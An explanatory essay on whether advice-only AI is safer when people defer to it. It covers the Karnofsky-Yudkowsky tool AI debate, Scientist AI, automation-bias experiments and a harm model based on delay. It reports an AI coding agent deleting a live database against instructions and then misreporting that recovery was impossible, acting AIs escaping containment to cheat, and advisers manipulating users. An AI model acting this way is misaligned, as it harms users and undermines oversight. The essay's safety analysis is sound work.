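# What safety remains when AI only advises and people follow its advice

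## What advice-only AI is, and what a person in between might add

In an advice-only deployment, an AI system provides information or recommendations, and nothing happens unless a person acts on them. A route planner on a phone, for example, shows a way to the airport, but the driver steers the car. An acting AI carries out its own decisions through tools, accounts or machines, as a car's stability control does when it corrects a skid without consulting the driver. The distinction concerns how people use a system, and the software may be the same in both cases. If the route planner were connected to the steering, it would become part of an acting AI.

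Advice-only AI looks safer than AI that acts on its own, mainly because a person can refuse wrong advice before it does harm. This protection is weaker than it looks, because people follow most of the advice AI systems give them, including wrong advice. Deference means doing what the AI recommends without independently judging whether it is right. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. The follow rate is the share of wrong advice that people carry out. At 100%, deference is complete, and the person carries out the advice without adding any judgement.

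Even when the follow rate is high, an AI that only advises may be safer than the same AI acting directly. This remaining safety gain is the residual benefit. For example, if an AI recommends too high a dose of a drug and a nurse gives it without a second thought, the patient may still come to less harm than if the AI had controlled a pump directly. The comparison has to be with the same AI, because comparing a less powerful adviser with a more powerful acting system would credit the person with a difference caused by the software.

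The adviser may also be mistaken, giving some wrong advice by accident, or misleading, choosing its advice to bring about something its users would reject. A safeguard that works well enough against accidental errors may do little against errors chosen to get past it.

### The dispute of 2012

The question of what the person adds goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI (it later became MIRI). As he understood the Institute's view, a machine vastly more intelligent than people would try to maximise a utility function, a numerical score of how good each outcome is, and nobody would be able to stop it, so everything depended on writing the right function. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected that this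 view overlooked a whole class of designs.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change a setting and see another. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, and he wrote two short programs to show how it differs from an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions score well, whereas the agent executes A. He thought that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the two steps and choose which second step to install. Watson, the IBM system that played *Jeopardy!*, could as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

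He gave two arguments for the tool. First, neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to display its results deceptively, though it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. Second, he argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and a tool would let people look at its results before acting. Releasing an all-powerful agent based on a theory about its goals would be an enormous gamble, with no experiment beforehand.

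He later explained what looking first would involve, using as his example AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. A program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy seemed safe, and carry it out by other means. They would repeat this until the results justified more automation. Examining the policy requires people who can tell a bad plan from a good one. They could also learn by carrying out a plan and seeing what happens, even if they had examined it carelessly, provided that the first bad plan left them able to try again.

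Eliezer Yudkowsky, the thinker most closely identified with the Institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that an English instruction such as "just make suggestions" does not specify a safe design. Someone has to give the program a criterion for choosing suggestions, and he argued that the obvious criteria all fail. If the criterion is how accurately users understand what will follow, the program can score well with a self-fulfilling prophecy. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine answers that he is certain to die soon, and the patient, in despair, ends his life. The forecast was correct, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the criterion is how good the user considers the outcome, a false explanation that leads to a "good" outcome scores higher than a true one that doesn't.

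In Karnofsky's version, a fixed procedure prints the plan and no utility function drives the printing, so the program never searches for the explanation with the best effect. That removes one source of manipulation, but a fixed procedure might still fail to make a superhuman plan intelligible, and Yudkowsky's argument was stronger on this point. If a player asked the chess computer Deep Blue why they must move a pawn, the true answer would be a search tree of billions of positions. If a machine proposed a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted, and would have to take it on faith. AIXI is worse still, because its users would have no idea what its internal models represented, and so would have no obvious way to print them in human terms.

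Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that advice is the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory without asking their owners, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Advice looks typical because people notice the software that talks to them. He thought builders usually leave the person out because human input costs too much or contributes too little. His argument concerns what people will build rather than whether advice is safe, but an advice-only arrangement will not protect anybody for long if its owners abandon it as soon as it slows them down.

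His most useful point for this question, though he made little of it, is that anyone choosing between these designs would need to understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He had thought about what people gain, and how much, when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but admitted that he had not made much progress on stating it precisely. Karnofsky's post had not done so either. Its account of the gain depended on a harmless machine and an attentive reader. It is hard to tell from the exchange whether any of that gain remains when the machine errs and the reader defers.

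In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published, Karnofsky later wrote that he still saw some potential in the tool approach, but a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its behaviour, seemed to him to make agents easier and faster to build than tools. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its output. This loss of transparency weakens his original case most, because the examining step depended on it.

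*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), an academic paper from the same year as the dispute, studied an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. It reviewed various methods of controlling such a system and concluded that an AI limited in this way might be safer than an unrestricted one but remains potentially dangerous. Karnofsky complained that the paper's oracle was an agent trapped in a box, with goals of its own, whereas his tool had none. That description is fair, but it also shows why the paper's verdict is more relevant here. Advice-only deployment restricts what a system is connected to, which does not settle whether the system has goals.

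### What Scientist AI takes out of the system

The most developed recent proposal limits both an AI system's goals and the actions available to it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. They claim that a system needs all three to pose a danger of humans losing control, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence and aims to eliminate goal-directedness. It also minimizes affordances, partly for redundancy.

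It has two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations and weighs them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and gives the probability that the answer is true, averaging over those theories. For any query there is one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system could not pick a different output for its effect on people. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates this, and they treat the resulting errors as an important part of the remaining research.

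LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, gives a simple example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the system outputs a probability of 0.05. Two features of the training are meant to keep the system from acquiring hidden goals. First, developers record a contested claim in the data only as the fact that a certain person made it, so the system has to estimate whether the claim is true and has no reason to imitate the speaker. Second, the training signal must never depend on the consequences of the system's outputs. LawZero explains this rule with a footballer who has to forecast his own team's result and could guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting defeat and then playing to lose. A system that has never been rewarded through the effects of its forecasts has no such incentive.

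Before releasing an answer, the system also estimates how likely some designated harm would be if the user received it, compares that with the likelihood if the user received nothing, and withholds the answer when the added risk passes a threshold. In July 2026, LawZero released a formal safety case for the design, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The safety case bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions. Recent incidents have driven interest in such designs. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes acting AIs that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

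If the design works, the AI won't mislead its users, but its honest probabilities can still be wrong, and a deferential user will act on them. The user may also restore the AI's affordances. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even inadvertently, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, executing the answers with outside software, and feeding the new observations back in. A person could do the software's part. A manager who asks every morning what to do next, does it, and reports the results in the evening has created the same loop. Yudkowsky left open how much that loop differs from an AI that takes the actions itself.

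### Two claims about the person in the middle

Arguments for advice-only deployment often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people will catch bad advice, and the second is that the arrangement makes things safer even when they don't. The rest of this discussion largely drops the first claim. How much that weakens the case for advice-only deployment depends on how often people follow the advice.

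A person who acts on an AI's advice can reduce losses by rejecting wrong advice or by limiting the damage when they follow it. In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong, and each wrong decision costs $10,000 when the AI acts directly, for a total loss of $200,000. If the AI only advises and people follow 90% of its advice, they carry out 18 of the 20 errors and lose $180,000, so their judgement saves $20,000. If they follow all of its advice, their judgement saves nothing. But an error might cost only $6,000 when a person carries it out, because somebody stops it halfway or repairs part of the damage. In that case all 20 errors together would cost $120,000, a saving of $80,000 even though nobody rejected any advice.

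If an AI makes *n* wrong decisions and people follow its advice at rate *f*, each error does harm *c* when the AI acts and *d* when a person carries it out. The total harm is then *nc* if the AI acts and *nfd* if it only advises. If people follow all the advice (*f* = 1), the difference is *n*(*c* − *d*), which is the residual benefit in its simplest form. It may not be positive. A driver who had to read a recommendation in the middle of a skid would be worse off than one whose car corrected it. The formula also leaves out the good advice that people wrongly reject, and it holds *n* fixed, although an arrangement that helps people learn from early errors could make later ones rarer.

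Five features of advice-only deployment might produce a residual benefit:

- Delay: time passes between the advice and the act, and new information may arrive before the harm is done.
- Reversal: people may carry out advice in steps that they can stop or undo.
- The record of advice: a written trail of what the AI recommended may let others find an error afterwards and prevent its repetition.
- A legally answerable person: somebody whom a court or regulator can hold responsible may take precautions that a machine has no reason to take.
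- Several independent advisers: if their errors are not correlated, so that one being wrong does not make another likelier to be wrong, disagreement between them may expose a mistake that the user would never have noticed alone.

An acting AI might have some of these features too. Its owners can install an approval gate, where it must stop until a person permits the next step, and they can log everything it does. If they could get a benefit just as easily that way, that benefit is a weak reason to prefer an AI that only advises.

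## How often people carry out wrong advice

The most direct way to measure the follow rate is to plant wrong advice and count how often people act on it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 participants in all. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose to consult ChatGPT through a chat window in the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation.

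The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Those who had the chatbot opened it on just over half the questions. When they opened it, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, not much less than the 92.7% if it was right. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, and these averages include the questions on which they never opened it. Having the chatbot also made people more confident (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of its answers were wrong.

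Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw put the follow rate at "over 80%", slightly above even the first experiment's figure.

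People without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, so many participants would have made the same mistakes unaided. The follow rate therefore overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. It is still the right measure of how well people filter out an AI's errors, because somebody who shares the AI's mistake is no better at blocking it than somebody who never thought about the question. The rate might be lower for an AI whose errors look strange to people, since this chatbot's errors were ones that people find natural.

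### Hurry, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. The deadline lowered accuracy among people working without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. The paper's two analyses conflict on whether it increased deference. In the experiment's own results, hurried participants followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time, against 74.6% for those with no deadline. The pooled analysis implies that hurried participants followed wrong answers about 80% of the time.

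Time pressure didn't make people better at rejecting wrong advice. In the pooled analysis, hurried participants overruled the chatbot and answered correctly only 6.2% of the time, and overruled it but still answered wrong 13.8% of the time. Some of those wrong answers may have been missed deadlines, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group followed wrong advice 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the others. It also followed good advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so people in this group were better at telling good advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious of advice in general.

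This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it may not carry over to ordinary work. The same people received the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. People often have money at stake in their work, and the threat of a lawsuit might have a similar effect, but immediate feedback is much rarer. A doctor may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong, and a manager who rejects a job applicant may never learn how the applicant would have performed. The feedback in the experiment was also unusually informative, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time and people could discover this within a few questions. If it had been wrong once in fifty questions, the feedback would mostly have encouraged people to trust it.

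### Trials with physicians

Experiments with reasoning puzzles are a poor guide to what professionals do in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

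Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. For the single most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases and the whole loss fell on the three with errors, accuracy on the most likely diagnosis dropped by about 29 percentage points in those three. This large drop cannot be converted directly into the rate at which physicians followed wrong advice, because a physician can reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. The errors remained a serious problem even though every participant had completed 20 hours of training. The trial did not measure how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

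Zwaan and others have objected that any wrong information would have had this effect, whether or not it came from an AI. Two studies offer some support for this. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed a specialist or an AI had written them. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that physicians given right and wrong advice about chest X-rays, labelled as coming from a human or an AI, could not filter out the wrong advice effectively.

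The objection is probably at least partly right about the cause. Some of what people call automation bias may be ordinary trust in a colleague, extended to a machine. But that doesn't make people any better at catching the AI's errors, because a physician who would have trusted a human specialist just as readily still acts on the AI's wrong advice. The objection matters more for remedies, since warnings about the particular failings of AI may not do much if the problem is trust in advice generally.

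### When the AI stops working

A person might miss isolated errors and still notice that a system has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a supposed AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also did not match the audio.

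The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The advice in the last block was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the advice was right. Participants therefore followed about 42% of it. This is well below the rate for the reasoning puzzles, but a system that is wrong every time ought to be the easiest to catch. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

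Half of the participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected committing first to protect people by giving them a considered opinion to compare with the advice. The unaided answers of those who committed first did not get worse as the AI declined, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

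In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and participants with its help were right 81% of the time. They made nearly twice as many errors as the AI would have made alone. A person who rejects some of the advice will reject some good advice too, and when most of the advice is good, this can do more harm than rejecting the bad advice prevents.

The highest follow rates among medical specialists come from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was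 wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The follow rate for wrong suggestions was therefore at most about 80% among the inexperienced radiologists and 55% among the very experienced. It could have been lower, because the scale has several categories and a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose wrongly.

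### Why the figure for pathologists is only 7%

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% among pathology experts, which seems to contradict all of this. The 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, the experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. In 38 cases, about 7% of the 560, this turned a right answer into a wrong one.

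The 560 estimates include every case in which the AI was right, but a follow rate would divide only by the cases in which it was wrong. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line in 140 cases (an invented figure), the same 38 changes would be 27% of the wrong advice. The difference matters most for a very accurate AI. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, this method can never give a rate above 2%, so users who defer completely would appear to reject almost all wrong advice.

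The method also leaves out cases in which the expert and the AI independently made the same mistake. That is reasonable for a study of bias, since the AI did not change the expert's mind. In practice, though, the expert would still have acted on the mistake.

The headline rate also leaves out partial deference. The experts' final estimates gave nearly as much weight to the AI's figure (0.44) as to their own earlier one (0.55). If the true figure and an expert's first estimate were both 40% and the AI's estimate was 10%, those weights would give a final estimate of roughly 26%. The expert would still count as correct, even though bad advice had moved them most of the way to the threshold. The headline rate doesn't show the effect of time pressure either. There were 19 harmful changes with a ten-second countdown and 19 without, but the average distance from the truth in those cases rose from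 19 to 28 percentage points with the countdown.

*Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026) gives a similarly low figure. Junior physicians classified fatty deposits in neck arteries from written reports, and 33 of their 800 readings, or 4.1%, were right without the AI and wrong with it. This figure is also low because the 800 readings include all the cases in which the AI was right.

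Expertise explains some of the remaining gap. More than half of the pathology experts had over 15 years of experience, and Rosbach and colleagues found that those with more experience relied on the AI less. The same was true in the mammogram study. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. In the heart-sound study, however, experience made no difference. Doctors who resist the AI can also miss useful advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), no cardiologist consistently accepted the AI's guidance about a narrowed heart valve, but those who accepted more of it generally improved more.

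The evidence is mixed on whether judging first protects people from wrong advice. Only the heart-sound study assigned people at random to judge before or after seeing the advice, and judging first did not protect them. The pathology experts had also made their own estimates beforehand, as had the participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), who read X-rays before seeing the AI's opinion. Wrong feedback lowered the accuracy of those X-ray readers by only 4.8 percentage points overall, though by 9.6 among students. These two studies might suggest that judging first helps, but the pathologists had two weeks to forget their first answers. Most of the gap between 7% and 73% probably comes from differences in how the studies count.

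### Evidence from real decisions

Nobody suffers when a participant in an experiment follows bad advice, and people might take more care when somebody could. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on AI advice about infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in 25% of cases, far less often than participants accepted wrong advice in the laboratory. In 10% of all cases, the reading led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. The gap between 25% and 10% suggests that accepting a wrong reading does not always lead to a harmful act.

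The clinicians in that study were reading a familiar kind of test with a familiar machine, whose mistakes they had presumably seen before. It would be risky to assume the same rate for a general-purpose chatbot that can argue fluently for whatever it recommends.

The ideal field evidence would compare decisions that a system made alone with decisions that it proposed and people reviewed. Michigan's MiDAS, a computer system that the state used to detect fraud in unemployment benefit claims, issued some findings automatically and others after staff had been involved. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of staff involvement, because nobody assigned the cases at random. If staff tended to see the more complicated cases, or those in which the claimant had replied to a questionnaire, a difference in error rates would partly reflect the kind of case. The error rates also would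 not show how often staff deferred to the software. Measuring that would require knowing how many wrong findings staff received from the software and how many of those they rejected.

### Whether long use makes people worse at checking

The experiments above were short. Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven questions, and the physicians in the heart-sound study listened to 40 recordings. In practice, people may work with the same AI for years, and their ability to do the task without it may decline.

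The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious growths on screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at several centres who had used such software, and raised the possibility that it had eroded their skills. Shaw and Nave cite the study as a sign that repeated deference can weaken unaided diagnosis. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period may explain part of the decline. The result is still plausible, because people who stop practising a skill usually get worse at it.

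People who lose skill would recognise fewer of the AI's errors and have less reason to back their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long reliance on an accurate system may increase trust while eroding skill. However, people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. They will see fewer mistakes from a better AI, so on balance the follow rate in a mature deployment of an accurate AI seems more likely to be above the laboratory figures than below them, although no study here measures it.

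### A running example

Suppose an organisation uses an AI that makes 10,000 recommendations a month, of which 2%, or 200, are wrong. If the AI acted alone, it would carry out all 200. If it only advises and people follow wrong advice 80% of the time, they carry out 160, so human review prevents 40 wrong actions a month.

An 80% follow rate is near the top of the measured range. It matches the ordinary conditions of Shaw and Nave's first and third experiments and the upper limit for inexperienced radiologists. It is deliberately pessimistic for experts but reasonable for ordinary staff using an AI that is right 98% of the time. The experiments with high follow rates all used advice that was wrong far more than 2% of the time, which should have made people more cautious. The table applies other measured rates to the same 200 errors.

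| Who receives the advice | Wrong advice followed | Wrong acts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | up to 80% | up to 160 |
| Users of a chatbot, all experiments (Shaw and Nave) | 73% | 146 |
| Users with payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 58% | 116 |
| Very experienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | up to 55% | up to 109 |
| Physicians with an AI that is always wrong (Schlicker and colleagues) | 42% | 83 |
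| Clinicians reading electrocardiograms (*Black Box Warning*) | 25% | 50 |

The spread is wide, and an organisation with skilled staff and quick feedback could do much better than 160. But it could count on that only if it planted errors of its own and measured how many its staff caught.

Even the saving of 40 is optimistic, because it assumes that people who reject wrong advice then do the right thing. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, about a quarter of those rejections ended in another wrong answer. The estimate also leaves out the 9,800 good recommendations. If people rejected 40 of those (0.4%) and did something equally harmful instead, the saving would disappear. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 7.3% of the good advice.

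## The delay between advice and action

Staff who follow most of an AI's wrong advice still need time to carry it out. They have to read each recommendation, open the file and send the payment or letter, whereas an AI that can act does so as soon as it decides. This delay can make an advice-only deployment safer in three ways. People may use the time to think. New information may arrive, or a third party may step in, before anyone acts. And because people work slowly, they can carry out only a limited amount of wrong advice before somebody notices the system's fault. Only the first effect depends on people's own judgement of the advice, so the other two might remain even when people defer completely.

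### How a slow pace limits the damage

Suppose all 10,000 cases in the running example are waiting at the start of the month. An acting AI works through them in an hour and makes 200 wrong decisions. Staff advised by the same AI handle 500 cases a day, ten of them with wrong advice. At a follow rate of 80%, they make eight wrong decisions a day. If somebody notices the fault after two days and stops the work, the staff will have made 16 wrong decisions, or 20 if they followed every recommendation.

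The staff's slowness accounts for 180 of the 184 wrong acts avoided, and their judgement accounts for four. In general:

wrong acts = cases per day × error share × follow rate × days to detection

In the example, this is 500 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 2 = 16. The follow rates in the experiments differ by a factor of three or four at most, but the pace can differ by far more. Staff who work eight hours a day are 160 times slower than this acting AI.

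The table shows the result for different detection times. For staff, the lower figure assumes they follow 80% of the advice, and the higher figure assumes they follow all of it.

| Who acts | When somebody notices the fault | Cases handled by then | Wrong acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting AI | After 6 minutes | 1,000 | 20 |
| Acting AI | After 2 days | 10,000 | 200 |
| Staff | After 2 days | 1,000 | 16 to 20 |
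| Staff | After 10 days | 5,000 | 80 to 100 |
| Staff | Not within the month | 10,000 | 160 to 200 |

The formula assumes that somebody notices the problem. If nobody does, the delay only spreads the same harm over a month. Deference makes the problem more likely to go unnoticed, because the staff who handle the cases are often best placed to see that something has gone wrong. Few participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study remarked on the AI's decline unprompted. When staff defer completely, somebody else probably has to discover the problem, such as a customer who complains or an auditor who checks the accounts.

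It also assumes that the errors have a common cause. If the 200 errors are unrelated, people can't learn how to prevent the rest by finding one, and switching the AI off would also lose the 98% of its advice that is right.

Finally, the time to detection may depend on the pace of action. Suppose an organisation investigates after five complaints, and each complaint arrives one working day after the error. Staff who make eight errors a day would have made about 13 by the time the fifth complaint arrived, while the acting AI would have made all 200. If complaints arrived within three minutes, the acting AI would have made only about 15. A slow pace is therefore most valuable when harm takes a long time to show.

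### Two failures without a gap

The American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its trading software, though not AI in the modern sense, placed orders without waiting for human approval. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. When the market opened, an obsolete function on the eighth server started sending orders and kept sending them after it had bought or sold enough. While handling 212 customer orders, the software made over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

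Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. These people would not have reviewed the software's advice well. But a trader who copied its orders by hand at five a minute, without questioning any of them, would have placed only 225 in the same 45 minutes. No firm would run this kind of trading by hand, which was Yudkowsky's point about the software people actually build.

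A slow pace prevents much less harm when a single act causes most of it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a Replit coding agent that could both write and run programs. Lemkin wrote in public posts that he had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, and that it then ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent would only plan and chat.

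That mode is an advice-only deployment, so Lemkin would have had to run the command himself. He might well have refused, since he was watching closely and had already forbidden changes. A user who pasted in every suggested command would still have deleted the database, a few seconds later. The deletion would count as one wrong act in the formula, and a daily limit on acts cannot prevent harm done by the first one.

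### Time for a correction to arrive

A patient's relative may mention an allergy before the nurse gives the drug, or a customer may call to say that the address on file is out of date. Corrections like these can stop a wrong action even if the person who received the advice never doubted it. The longer the delay between advice and action, the more likely a correction is to arrive in time.

Suppose that corrections arrive at random, on average once every ten days for each case with wrong advice. The chance that one arrives within *D* days is then 1 − e^(−*D*/10), or about 0.4% for one hour, 18% for two days and 63% for ten days. If staff defer completely and all 200 wrong recommendations wait two days, corrections would prevent about 36 wrong acts. If they wait only an hour, corrections would prevent fewer than one. The rate is invented, and the true one must vary widely between a hospital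 ward, where people bring news all day, and an office that processes forms.

The correction also has to reach somebody who is able and willing to stop the act, and that person may still defer to the AI. If the nurse hears about the allergy, asks the AI whether the drug is still safe and accepts a wrong answer, the delay has not helped. A pharmacist who checks the prescription with the same AI may not add much protection either. When people defer to the AI, the delay makes them safer only if the new information is strong enough to outweigh the advice or a third party is independent enough to overrule it.

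### Whether waiting improves judgement

People who have to wait might use the time to form their own opinion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to do one of three things before seeing it: wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image, give their own answer, or click a button.

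When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, participants chose it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time if they met an obstacle. The obstacles raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three obstacles, so their result does not show how much waiting alone contributed. The 30-second wait also came before the advice, when participants could see only the meal. In an advice-only deployment, most of the delay comes after the person has seen the advice.

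The evidence that hurry makes people worse at filtering advice is somewhat better, though still mixed. In Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues' *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the recommendation along with the puzzle followed 41% of the wrong or inferior recommendations. With timers on the screen, they followed 59%, and their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41.

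Their earlier experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase. Each participant alternated between periods with and without timers, and those who had worked with a timer kept working much the same way after it was removed. This might matter more for real workplaces than the main result, because if the habit of hurrying lasts, staff may not become careful again when they have more time.

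Rosbach and colleagues saw a similar shift among their pathology experts, who gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without a countdown and 0.48 with one. Shaw and Nave's results on time pressure conflicted. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and others, who found that people usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to revise an answer they had already given. One explanation that fits most of these results is that hurried people keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they saw it before forming their own.

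Removing a severe deadline is different from adding time to an ordinary task. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats extra time as a remedy for anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. According to Swaroop and colleagues, its experiments found that people with more time moved further from the AI's answer and closer to what they knew themselves. This is some of the most direct evidence that a delay between advice and action can help.

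An experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) counts against this. It asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision on a civic question, in either 10 or 30 minutes. Those who worked alone at first wrote much better essays when they had 30 minutes. Those who had a chatbot from the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes. The chatbot did not give deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment does not measure how well people catch errors. But it suggests that people who start with an AI's help may not make much use of extra time.

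People may also misread the wait itself. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer from the same model. The wait did not change how often people sent prompts or copied text. But the 2-second group rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than the 9- and 20-second groups did (6.09 and 6.11), although the longer delays were artificial. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was deliberating, and only five described using the time to plan or reread the instructions. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, and Tan and colleagues did not test whether anyone caught wrong advice. Still, a delay that makes the AI look careful seems as likely to increase deference as to reduce it.

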